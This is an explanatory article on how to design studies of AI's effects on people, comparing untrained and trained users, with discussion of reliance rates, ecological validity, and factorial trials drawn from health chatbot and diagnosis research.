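# Testing AI's effects on people: untrained users or trained users?

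## What does it mean to test AI users as they come, or to train them first?

In studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people, researchers give participants an AI system and measure what they then do. Researchers must decide how much participants should know about the system before the measuring starts. Participants can use it with no more help than any customer gets, or they can first learn how to use it and where it fails.

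Health chatbots, which millions of people now consult about symptoms, are a good example. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to a typed request. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios. Participants were asked what conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups had a chat window connected to an LLM, which for one group was OpenAI's GPT-4o. A fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. Participants received no lesson about chatbots.

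In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 592 Australians without a university education. They had taught about two thirds of them which health questions are risky to put to ChatGPT. The trained group was then less inclined than the control group to ask it for personal advice, such as what a blood test result means, but just as inclined to ask it general questions, such as what gout is.

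One experiment could test both trained and untrained users. Half the participants would first take a lesson that includes advice on describing symptoms, and everyone would then work through the same scenarios with the same chatbot. There is good reason to expect the two groups' results to differ. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations from their study and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Somebody who had learnt to supply such details might well get a better answer. But a person who has just heard that chatbots make mistakes may also dismiss a correct instruction to go to hospital.

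### The two conditions

In the **as-deployed condition**, people use an AI product with only the help and information that ordinary users get. In the **trained-user condition**, researchers teach people something about the AI before measuring how they use it.

A faithful as-deployed study gives participants whatever guidance ordinary users get. If a product ships with a tutorial or a warning label, the study keeps them. If a hospital trains every nurse before it switches on a new system, the study tests trained nurses, because withholding the training would create a situation that doesn't occur in practice. As-deployed participants also aren't always beginners. Everyone in the trial by Ayre and colleagues had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, including the control group, who looked at an infographic on healthy eating instead of taking the lesson.

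Some researchers imitate untrained users without recruiting any. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye cases and short, plain requests like those a layperson might type. The researchers' reason was that most of the public has had no AI training. This method excludes expert prompting, but also the omissions and misunderstandings of real users.

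Developers can also change the product instead of training users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a minimally prompted chatbot with two versions of an agent that takes people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. The study was offered to 5,960 adults in the United States through the Google Health App. Clinicians rated the conversations with the agents more comprehensive than those with the chatbot and about equally safe. Such an agent provides some of the guidance that a lesson would otherwise give. Since every user would get the agent, a test of it still belongs to the as-deployed condition.

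### From task instructions to practice

Training is a matter of degree. Task instructions, which every study needs, are at the low end. Bean and colleagues explained what each of the five courses of action meant and offered "suspected broken bone" as an example of a specific answer. These instructions take a few minutes to read and teach nothing about the AI, so they are compatible with the as-deployed condition. But instructions can still make a study less realistic. The chatbot users in that experiment had to consult the LLM at least once per scenario, while people at home can choose not to use one.

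A little more training covers how to operate the tool, such as where to type, how to attach a document, and how to open the sources behind an answer. Research reports usually omit how long this training takes. A few minutes should be enough for a plain chat window, but a system built into hospital records could need much longer.

Prompting advice is about how to word requests. It can be a sheet of tips that takes minutes to read, or part of a longer lesson. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school that included it. Small groups of pupils received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

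Warnings about failures can be very short. Ayre and colleagues used an animation of three minutes and 40 seconds, or a series of seven images that participants had to keep on screen for at least one minute. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high school seniors read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly.

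Practice with feedback is the most demanding form of training for participants, who try the AI on sample cases and then find out how they did. It can be as brief as two sample tasks or fill much of a workshop lasting an hour or two. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with the help of an AI, and gave them two practice reviews with feedback before the 16 that counted. Both groups in the experiment did the practice, so the study had no wholly untrained group. Because the participants were ordinary members of an online panel, a reader who looks only at who took part could easily mistake it for a test of untrained users.

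Real lessons often combine these elements. The two-hour workshop by Clerc and colleagues covered how LLMs generate text and why they go wrong, along with prompting and practice in judging answers. Such teaching aims at what educators call AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work, what they do well, how they fail and how to use them. A broad lesson may be sensible for a school class, but if the pupils then do better, nobody can tell which part of the lesson helped.

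### Knowing the AI and knowing the subject

Training in the use of AI is different from expertise in the subject matter. A cardiologist may never have used a chatbot, and a programmer who knows how LLMs produce text may be unable to tell heartburn from a heart attack. Each has some protection against a wrong medical answer. The cardiologist can recognize the medical error, while the programmer may know that an LLM will answer fluently even when the question left out something essential, and so look for a second source.

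Subject expertise by itself does not make people good at using AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only its verdict, the tutors were wrong in 20.6% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 13.4% for the lay participants. The tutors presumably trusted their own judgement more and so overruled the AI. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

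Research does not always separate skill with AI from expertise in the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 relied on lay users or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Their text treats the two kinds of knowledge as separate factors, but their classification contrasts "novices" with a single group of "domain/AI users". Experiments can also mix the two. If an experiment compares doctors who have had a lesson in AI with laypeople who have not, the groups differ in both kinds of knowledge, so the result cannot show the effect of the lesson.

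### What the studies measure

The most familiar outcome is performance, meaning how good the person's final answer or piece of work is. Bean and colleagues counted how often participants chose the course of action that three doctors had agreed on. Clerc and colleagues marked each pupil's written answers to six science problems and converted the total to a score out of 20.

Reliance is what people do with the AI's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. People may follow a system they do not much trust because it saves time. Questionnaires about trust or future plans are therefore weaker evidence of reliance than a record of decisions. Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, knowledge and trust, and they acknowledge that people whose intentions change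 may not change their behaviour. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that the surveys and experiments on symptom checking were also based largely on intentions.

Harm is the hardest of the three to observe. Bean and colleagues reported separately how often people judged a condition too mild and how often too serious, because the first mistake may leave an emergency untreated, while the second sends a healthy person to hospital. But their participants responded to vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real situations, so no patient was at risk. How far the results carry over to real illness is a question of external and ecological validity. Ibrahim and colleagues also list harms that build up slowly, such as professionals losing their diagnostic skill or whole organisations repeating the same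 AI error. An hour-long experiment cannot detect these harms, whether its users are trained or untrained.

### Overreliance, underreliance and two rates

**Overreliance** means following AI output when it is wrong. **Underreliance** means rejecting or ignoring AI output when it is right and would have helped. The simplest way to count both is to compare the person's final answer with the AI's advice, as ten of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis do. But the two may match by coincidence. Someone who already believed that a dangerous headache was harmless, and then read the same thing from a chatbot, counts as overreliant even if the chatbot had no effect on their answer.

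Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by asking for two answers. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Cases in which the first answer and the advice agree drop out, because they cannot show whom the person relied on. Two rates describe the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
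- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A perfect user would score 100% on both rates. Any shortfall in the first rate is underreliance, and any shortfall in the second is overreliance.

A person might start out wrong in 40 cases where the AI is right, and switch to the AI's answer in 30 of them. Relative AI reliance is then 30/40, or 75%, and the person underrelies in the other ten. In 20 further cases the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer in eight. Relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40%, and the person overrelies in the other 12 cases, or 60%. If there are also 20 cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake from the start and the person sticks to it, the simpler count gives 80% overreliance, because the person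 ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 32 of the 40 cases where the AI is wrong. Yet the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 12 of those cases.

Training could raise one rate and lower the other. Suppose the same person takes a lesson about AI mistakes and becomes more suspicious of all advice, good and bad. The figures after the lesson are invented for illustration:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
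|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (of 40) | 30 (75%) | 20 (50%) |
| Held firm when the AI was wrong (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right in the end (of 60) | 38 | 34 |

The lesson halves overreliance, from 60% to 30%, but the person gets fewer cases right. With a worse AI, the lesson could help. If the AI had been right in 20 of the disputed cases and wrong in 40, the same rates would give 31 right answers before the lesson and 38 after it. Whether such a lesson helps depends on how often the AI errs and which errors do the most damage. Teaching the person to tell good advice from bad would lead them to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice, but it is much harder than teaching general suspicion.

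Experiments have found several of these patterns. Puppart and Aru found that their text barely changed overreliance, but students ignored correct advice more often. In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%, so their main fault was ignoring good advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to about 39% and relative self-reliance did not change significantly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that physicians more readily accepted both right and wrong advice when they thought its citations supported it.

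Researchers disagree about which users to test. Some favour the as-deployed condition, in which people use the product with whatever knowledge they already have, because they think a study should measure what happens to the product's actual users. Others favour the trained-user condition, which measures what the product does for people who know how to use it, so that nobody mistakes a user's inexperience for a defect of the AI.

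## Does a more realistic study tell us more?

Testing untrained people is appealing because it looks more like real life, where most chatbot users have had no training. Psychologists call this resemblance ecological validity, and they have argued for decades about what the term means and how much the resemblance matters. Their experiments were mostly about memory and perception, but their arguments apply to AI with few changes.

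### Two meanings of ecological validity

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term "ecological validity", used it more narrowly to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. People rely on cues because they cannot directly perceive much of what they need to know. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science* gives the example of a banana's colour, which indicates how ripe it is. If greengrocers dyed their bananas, colour would no longer correlate with ripeness and would be useless as a cue, however natural the shop looked.

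This older meaning fits AI fairly well. A user who cannot check a chatbot's answer has to go by cues such as a confident tone, a citation or the amount of detail. How well each cue correlates with a correct answer depends on the product and the kind of question. Teaching people how an AI fails largely means teaching them which cues to trust.

Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for something closer to what people now mean by realism. Researchers usually take care that their participants resemble the population they want to describe, and Brunswik wanted them to sample tasks and situations with the same care. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* that researchers following this method first specify the conditions to which they want to generalize, and then how the experiment represents them. An AI experiment with 600 participants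 and eight questions would do badly by this standard, because it would support conclusions about people much better than conclusions about questions.

Later psychologists stopped distinguishing the two ideas. Martin Orne used "ecological validity" for whether experimental findings generalize outside the laboratory, and Ulric Neisser used it as a reminder that an experiment may differ from everyday life in crucial ways. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, considers both uses legitimate, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. Suppose researchers write false chatbot answers for a study and make them as fluent and detailed as the true ones. If the real product's errors tend to be vague, participants lose a cue that real users have, and the study will exaggerate overreliance. This problem doesn't arise if the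 real errors are just as fluent and detailed.

Holleman and colleagues are more critical of how researchers now use the term "ecological validity". They found researchers applying it to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, data and even theories, usually without defining it. The dispute dates back to the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had not identified any specific problem with the boxes and had simply called them unnatural.

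Holleman and colleagues think that critics of laboratory experiments still make Mills's mistake. "The real world" covers many different situations, and people baking a cake together may well look at each other differently from people sharing a meal. Holleman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to specify which context they are interested in. In AI research, calling a study realistic because its participants were untrained is not enough. Readers also need to know what the participants already knew, which version of the product they had, what they were asking about and what they stood to lose.

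### External validity

Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and his 1960s handbook with Julian Stanley made the distinction standard. **Internal validity** is how confidently we can attribute a difference between study groups to the thing being tested. **External validity** is how far a causal finding holds for other people, settings, products and outcomes. In their 2002 successor to that handbook, William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Campbell treated validity as a property of conclusions, so a single experiment may support one conclusion well and another badly.

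External validity is easy to confuse with realism. A company might give a chatbot to a random half of its customer service staff, without training, and measure their work for a month. This study would be realistic, and the random choice would give it good internal validity, but the result may hold only for that company because of its particular customers and managers. An artificial experiment, by contrast, might find an effect that appears everywhere.

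The users in a study may have more or less training than the people its result is applied to. Whether a finding from untrained users holds for trained ones, or the reverse, is therefore a question of external validity. Testing one group rather than the other does not by itself give a study external validity.

### The case for artificial experiments

Neisser argued most forcefully for realism at a 1978 conference on memory. He complained of a "thundering silence" on questions ordinary people ask, such as why appointments are hard to remember or why we can't remember early childhood. He thought a century of laboratory work had produced mainly principles that any student already knew.

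Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, replied by imagining early chemists being urged to give up test tubes and study chemistry where it naturally occurs, in rising dough and rusting armour. They argued that whether a study's method is lifelike is a separate question from whether its conclusions apply widely. Everyone would like both, so the dispute is only about studies that have one without the other.

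One of Banaji and Crowder's examples of a lifelike method was a study of a woman's memory of a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia. Three months afterwards her husband, the researcher, asked her how often each of 27 kinds of event, such as posting a card, had happened. As one would expect, she did better than people who had not been on the trip. For contrast they chose an experiment by Landauer and Bjork, in which people sat at a screen and memorized made-up names. Recall improved when the gaps between repetitions grew steadily longer, a finding that anyone revising for an exam can use. Banaji and Crowder added that real situations differ in so many uncontrolled ways that a result from one may not hold in another.

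Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) defends experiments that were never meant to generalize. An experiment can show that something *can* happen, even if it rarely does, or test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. Mook's example, which Banaji and Crowder quote, was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys and artificial mothers made of wire mesh or terry cloth. Monkeys in the wild meet neither, but the infants' preference for the cloth mother counted against the theory that the young love their mothers because their mothers feed them. *Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983) argues similarly that, in consumer research, external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

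Mook's argument offers a reasonable defence of testing trained users. Suppose people who have learnt to describe symptoms fully get the right advice from a chatbot almost every time. Hardly any real users have had this training, but the result would still show that the model has the necessary medical knowledge and that any failures with untrained users have another cause. Mook also observed that an artificial setting can strengthen a finding. If participants follow bad advice even when they have just been warned about AI errors and are paid for accuracy, there is more reason to worry about users who have had neither the warning nor the payment.

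The defence covers only claims about what can happen. A company that tests its product on trained users and then advertises the benefit to the general public is claiming something about what does happen, so it needs evidence from the general public. The as-deployed condition also has a weakness, similar to the one Banaji and Crowder saw in everyday memory research. If untrained users do badly, the cause may be the model, the screen design or the way they worded their requests, and researchers cannot tell which from the overall score.

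The comparison with chemistry is also less convincing for AI than for memory. Yeast works the same way in a flask as in a loaf, and Banaji and Crowder assumed that memory, too, follows the same laws everywhere. But the share of users who ignore a chatbot's advice to call an ambulance depends on who the users are and on a product that its developer may replace within months. Measuring that share requires studying people much like the real users. A controlled experiment is better suited to explaining why they ignore the advice. Banaji and Crowder themselves accepted that some sciences need observation in natural settings to define what they are studying, and that principles found in the laboratory need thorough testing outside it.

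### How often do laboratory results hold outside?

In 1999 the psychologists Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman used 21 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) to compare the sizes of laboratory and field effects on 38 topics. The correlation was 0.73, and they concluded that psychological laboratories produce externally valid results, meaning results that also hold outside the laboratory.

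Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.71 according to *Lèt psykologiske labforsøk seg gjenskapa?* (2012) in Tidsskrift for Norsk psykologforening. But Mitchell found large differences between branches of psychology. Laboratory results predicted field results most reliably in industrial and organizational psychology, which studies people at work. Effects changed sign most often in social psychology, meaning that something that helped in the laboratory did harm outside it, or the reverse. Large effects carried over to the field more reliably than medium and small ones.

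How well results carried over also varied within fields. According to The Psychologist, studies of how people evaluate others' performance at work carried over less well than studies of other topics in organizational psychology, and laboratory findings on gender differences were especially unlikely to carry over. Social psychology's results may have carried over poorly partly because many of its effects are small, and a slight change can reverse the sign of a small effect.

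A correlation of 0.7 means only that topics with large effects in the laboratory tend to have large effects in the field. It would be just as high if every effect were half as large in the field. The correlation also depends on which topics are compared. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed social science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in both settings. They found a rank correlation of 0.73, but cautioned that the ad hoc selection of such pairs may distort the figure. Meta-analyses also exist only for topics that many people have already studied, and research on how people use chatbots is still new.

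For AI, the differences between fields are probably more useful than the average. Experiments on office tasks resemble the organizational research that carried over well, while experiments on trust and persuasion are closer to social psychology, where results often reversed. A short lesson on AI errors often has only a small effect, and small effects are the least likely to hold in a different setting.

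### Is it worth leaving the laboratory?

Researchers in human-computer interaction also argued about whether usability tests in the field were worth the extra money and time. In a usability test, people try out a product while observers note what goes wrong. In 2004, Jesper Kjeldskov and colleagues compared laboratory and field tests in *Is It Worth the Hassle?* Six people used a mobile system for hospital work in a laboratory that recreated important parts of the ward, and six others used it in the field. The researchers concluded that the field test added very little, since the laboratory had revealed the same usability problems.

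Christian Monrad Nielsen and colleagues answered in 2006 with *It's Worth the Hassle!* They tested a mobile system in exactly the same way in the laboratory and in the field, and found significantly more problems in the field. Some of these, which concerned the style of interaction and the mental effort of using the device, appeared only in the field.

Both comparisons were small, and they need not contradict each other. A laboratory can replace the field if it reproduces whatever causes the problems, but researchers may not know in advance what that is. With a device that nurses carry around a ward, the cause may be noise, walking or interruptions. A chatbot looks much the same on a survey website as it does at home. The greater difference is that people in a study ask a question because a researcher gave it to them, rather than because they want to know the answer, and moving the study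 into their homes would not change that.

### Untrained people in unnatural situations

A study with untrained participants can still be very different from ordinary use. Nearly all of the 22 reliance experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used lay participants, but nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a working system. Twenty had people decide alone before seeing the AI's advice, as the two reliance rates require, whereas someone with a question outside a study may well go straight to the chatbot.

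In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether that last difference matters. They took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers use to compare LLMs. In the main study, 650 people recruited online answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, without being told how to use it. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. For the chatbot questions, half the participants had to give their own answer first, while the rest could consult the chatbot at once.

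With GPT-4o, the order made almost no difference. Accuracy averaged about 75% over the five sets of questions either way. With the weaker model, people who answered first did slightly better on all five sets, averaging about 70% instead of 67%. Each of these differences is small enough to be chance. If they are real, a likely reason is that the weaker model gave more bad answers, and people who have already worked on a problem are better able to notice a bad answer. The order also affected GPT-4o's lead over the weaker model, which was nine percentage points when people went straight to the AI and five when they answered first.

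Chang and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the experiment were unlike ordinary use. Participants had not chosen the questions and worked through 13 in a row. As in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, they had to use the chatbot at least once per question, which ruled out the most obvious form of underreliance, not using it at all. They also could not copy and paste the question, because the researchers reasoned that people usually have their own questions in their heads and must put them into words. That is true of someone with a headache but not of a student with a worksheet on the screen, so the restriction makes the experiment more realistic for the first use and less realistic for the second.

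Chang and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each correct answer to make them care about the answers. Accuracy was only about three points higher in a pilot study with this bonus than in one without it. *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep* (1982), an article on laboratory research into aggression, argues that generalization depends more on what participants take the situation to mean than on its outward realism. A small bonus may make people try a little harder, but it probably won't make a physics question feel like a worrying symptom.

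Long series of decisions may also cause overreliance. Zelun Tony Zhang and his co-authors noticed that experiments reporting overreliance typically gave people between 20 and 50 tasks in succession, and wondered whether boredom was producing the result. In their study, *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a prediction from a simple statistical model shown above the text. The researchers arranged the tasks in ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction per block, so that they could track overreliance as it developed. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks.

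In the single session, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, while the time spent on each biography fell by more than half. People who had breaks did no better, though they should have if tiredness were the cause. They overrelied more in one analysis, but a comparison of each person's overall rate showed no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the breaks did not relieve tiredness, since participants complained about the number of sessions. Another possibility is that people trust an AI more the longer they use it, in which case overreliance would also rise in ordinary use.

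The experiment had too few participants to settle the question. It also predates most research on chatbots, and a one-word prediction above a biography is quite unlike a conversation. Its block design is still useful, because an average over 50 tasks doesn't show whether people were overreliant from the start or became so. Comparisons of trained and untrained users have the same problem, since a lesson that works for the first ten tasks but has worn off by the fortieth could have the same average effect as one that works weakly throughout.

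### Testing conversations instead of answers

In many AI evaluations, a researcher sends the model a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies, without involving any users. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, object that such tests usually assess one reply at a time, although some harms build up over a long exchange in which each reply seems harmless. The tests also assume one universal user, when people differ in knowledge, state of mind and how they approach the system. And they measure the model's output instead of its effects on people. Finding manipulative language in a reply, for instance, does not establish that it changed anyone's decision.

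ChatBench offers some support for this view. Chang and colleagues gave the same questions to the models alone and to people using them. GPT-4o alone got 85% of the high school mathematics questions right when it could answer in its own words, while people using it got 70% to 73%. Only 34% of all the conversations went as the standard test assumes, with the user passing on the question more or less intact, the model answering and the user submitting that answer.

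The researchers also looked at conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right. In 36% of them, the model had given the correct answer and the person did not use it. In the rest, it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out something essential. A test without users would reveal neither problem. Training in when to accept advice might help with the first, and training in prompting might help with the second.

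Researchers can add some realism with little effort. Standard tests often require the model to reply with a single letter, and scores from these tests differed from users' scores by an average of 21 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, as a chatbot would, the difference fell to ten points. The rest of the gap comes from what people do, which can't be reproduced by changing how the model is scored.

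Simulated users, LLMs that play the part of a person, could replace real people in some studies. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues see a use for them where testing real people would be unethical, but warn that they can misrepresent marginalized groups. Chang and colleagues found that their simulated user made too few human mistakes and so greatly overestimated how well people would do. Its predictions improved after they trained it on real conversations from the experiment, with the correlation for GPT-4o rising from 0.41 to 0.63. A simulation not trained on real people's mistakes may therefore be an especially poor substitute for untrained users.

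Records of real conversations come closest to actual use. They show people asking their own questions for their own reasons, and there are enough of them to reveal rare events. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues note that companies seldom share these records, that they raise privacy problems, and that it is hard to establish causes from them. The last problem is serious for studies of whether training helps. Users who have sought out a lesson in AI probably differ from other users in many ways, so comparing their conversations cannot isolate the lesson's effect. To do that, researchers have to choose at random who gets the lesson, which makes the study less like ordinary use.

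## What effect does each kind of study measure?

Suppose researchers randomly assign whether people get an AI system and whether they first take a lesson in how to use it. Some people get both, some get only one, and some get neither. Everyone then works through the same medical scenarios, and the researchers count how often each group chooses the right course of action. The figures in this example are invented.

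| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 62% |
| AI | 58% | 70% |
| Effect of AI | −2 points | +8 points |

AI access lowers accuracy by two percentage points among untrained people and raises it by eight among trained people. The gap between these two effects, ten points, is the **interaction** between AI and training. If Y(1,0) stands for the average score with AI and no training, Y(0,1) for the average with training and no AI, and so on, then

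interaction = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] = (70 − 62) − (58 − 60) = 10

Comparing the effect of training with and without AI gives the same ten-point difference, since the lesson adds two points for people without AI and 12 for people with it. A lesson about AI might help people who don't have AI if, for example, it teaches them to describe symptoms fully, which also improves web searches.

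### The effect depends on who the users are

An **estimand** is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including for whom and under what conditions. Medical statisticians adopted the term because trial reports often leave this unclear. *The estimands framework*, a primer for medical researchers, gives the example of an asthma trial in which some patients stopped taking the drug early or needed rescue treatment. Readers could not tell from the statistical methods whether the reported benefit was meant to include what happened to those patients. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials*, checked 50 trial protocols and found that none explicitly described the estimand for the main outcome.

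In the invented example, the answer to "Does AI help people judge symptoms?" depends on whether users have been trained. If ordinary users have had no training, an as-deployed study estimates an effect of −2 points, while a trained-user study estimates +8. Newspapers could report that the two studies contradict each other even if both were flawless.

A health ministry might want a third quantity, the average effect across everyone who actually uses the product. If a share *p* of users is trained, that average is

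−2 × (1 − *p*) + 8 × *p* = −2 + 10*p*

The average effect is −1 point when 10% of users are trained, zero when 20% are, and positive above that. So the same product can harm users on average in one country and help them in another, only because more people in the second country have learnt to use it.

This average depends on whether each user or each question gets equal weight. If the trained 10% of users are enthusiasts who ask 30% of all the questions, the effect is −1 point per user but +1 point per question. The formula also assumes that real users who chose to take a lesson respond to AI as the randomly trained participants did.

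Researchers rarely run all four groups. Which two they compare determines what they measure:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people with AI and without it | −2 | Effect of AI for untrained people |
| Trained people with AI and without it | +8 | Effect of AI for trained people |
| Trained people with AI, untrained people without it | +10 | AI and training combined |
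| AI users with training and without it | +12 | Effect of training for people who have AI |

The third comparison is the easiest to misread. It arises when researchers train only the AI group, because teaching people about a tool they won't receive seems pointless. The resulting +10 is the sum of the eight points that AI adds for trained people and the two that the lesson adds without AI. (It equals the interaction only by coincidence in these figures.) A company that reported the ten points as the benefit of its AI would overstate the benefit for trained users and get the sign wrong for untrained users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises researchers against bundling AI with other changes, such as additional training.

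The last comparison is typical of research on AI lessons, including the high school experiment by Puppart and Aru. It can show that a lesson works, but not that people are better off with the AI than without it. In the example, training would look very successful even if trained people with AI had scored 61%, one point lower than trained people without it.

Some experiments have three groups. In one, management consultants worked without AI, with AI, or with AI after some training. This design measures the effect of AI on untrained people and the effect of training on people who use AI. It can measure the effect of AI on trained people only if the training would not affect people working without AI. That assumption is plausible for training on where to click, but much less plausible for training on how to analyse a problem.

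### The two-by-two trial and its cost

Statisticians call the full four-group design a two-by-two factorial trial. Medical researchers often use it to test two treatments at once. They usually compare everyone who got the first treatment with everyone who did not, regardless of whether they got the second, and then do the same for the second. Every participant counts towards both comparisons, so one trial can replace two separate trials. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* recommends the design when one treatment is unlikely to change the benefit of the other.

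AI and training fail that condition because the lesson is meant to change how AI affects people. In the example, the two groups with AI average 64% and the two without it average 61%, so the pooled or "main" effect of AI is +3 points. This is the right figure for a population in which half the users are trained. If only 10% are trained, the average effect is −1 point, and a developer who quoted the main effect would report a harmful effect as a benefit.

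*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* describes a similar mismatch in medicine, where researchers pool the groups for efficiency although they want the effect of one treatment alone. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) recommends that researchers specify at the outset how the estimand handles the second treatment, and use the interaction between the treatments to judge whether pooling was reasonable. For AI research, this would mean stating whether the effect is for users who had the lesson, users who didn't, or a specified mixture of the two.

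The drawback of reporting the effects separately is that each estimate is less certain. Suppose 1,600 people are split into four groups of 400, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of an estimate indicates how far it is likely to be from the truth by chance. For one group's average, it is 20/√400, or one point. When researchers add or subtract independent averages, the squared standard errors add up. The interaction involves all four group averages, so its standard error is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or two points. The main effect compares two halves of the sample, 800 people each, so its standard error is only one point.

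If the trial happened to reproduce the invented figures exactly, the results would be:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of AI | +3 | 1.0 | +1 to +5 |
| Effect for untrained people | −2 | 1.4 | −5 to +1 |
| Effect for trained people | +8 | 1.4 | +5 to +11 |
| Interaction | +10 | 2.0 | +6 to +14 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* both give a common rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect a main effect of the same size. The rule comes from the fact that standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. If the interaction is only half as large as the main effect, the trial needs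 16 times as many people.

The invented interaction is unusually large, so 1,600 people are enough to detect it. If a short lesson changed the effect from −2 points to +1, the interaction would be three points, and the same trial would probably miss it. Researchers might then conclude that training makes no difference, even though their trial was too small to detect a difference of that size.

Although the interaction is large, the trial cannot establish that AI harms untrained people, because the interval for that effect includes zero. A simpler trial with 1,600 untrained people, half of them with AI, would reduce the standard error from 1.4 points to 1 point. Researchers who only want to know how a product affects its current, untrained users are therefore better off putting everyone in the as-deployed condition. The factorial trial is worth the loss of precision when someone has to decide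 whether to provide training, or when the share of trained users is unknown and the result has to apply to different mixes of trained and untrained users.

A simpler alternative is to measure participants' AI literacy before the trial and compare the effect of AI on people with high and low scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting this information in any case. But the comparison can't show what a lesson would achieve, because AI literacy was not randomly assigned. It also needs as many participants as a factorial trial, because the difference between the two effects is still an interaction.

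### A factorial trial in lung cancer diagnosis

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, ran two experiments with 576 medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China. The first had the full two-by-two design, with 84 people in each of four groups. Everyone learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, but only half saw an AI system's output while learning. Everyone then diagnosed 30 cases, half of each training group with the AI's output and half without. The AI outlined suspicious nodules, listed measurements such as their size, and gave a probability that they were malignant. At a cutoff of 50%, it was right in about 85% of cases.

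| Average accuracy | Learned without AI | Learned with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI during the 30 cases | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| AI during the 30 cases | 75.5% | 81.3% |
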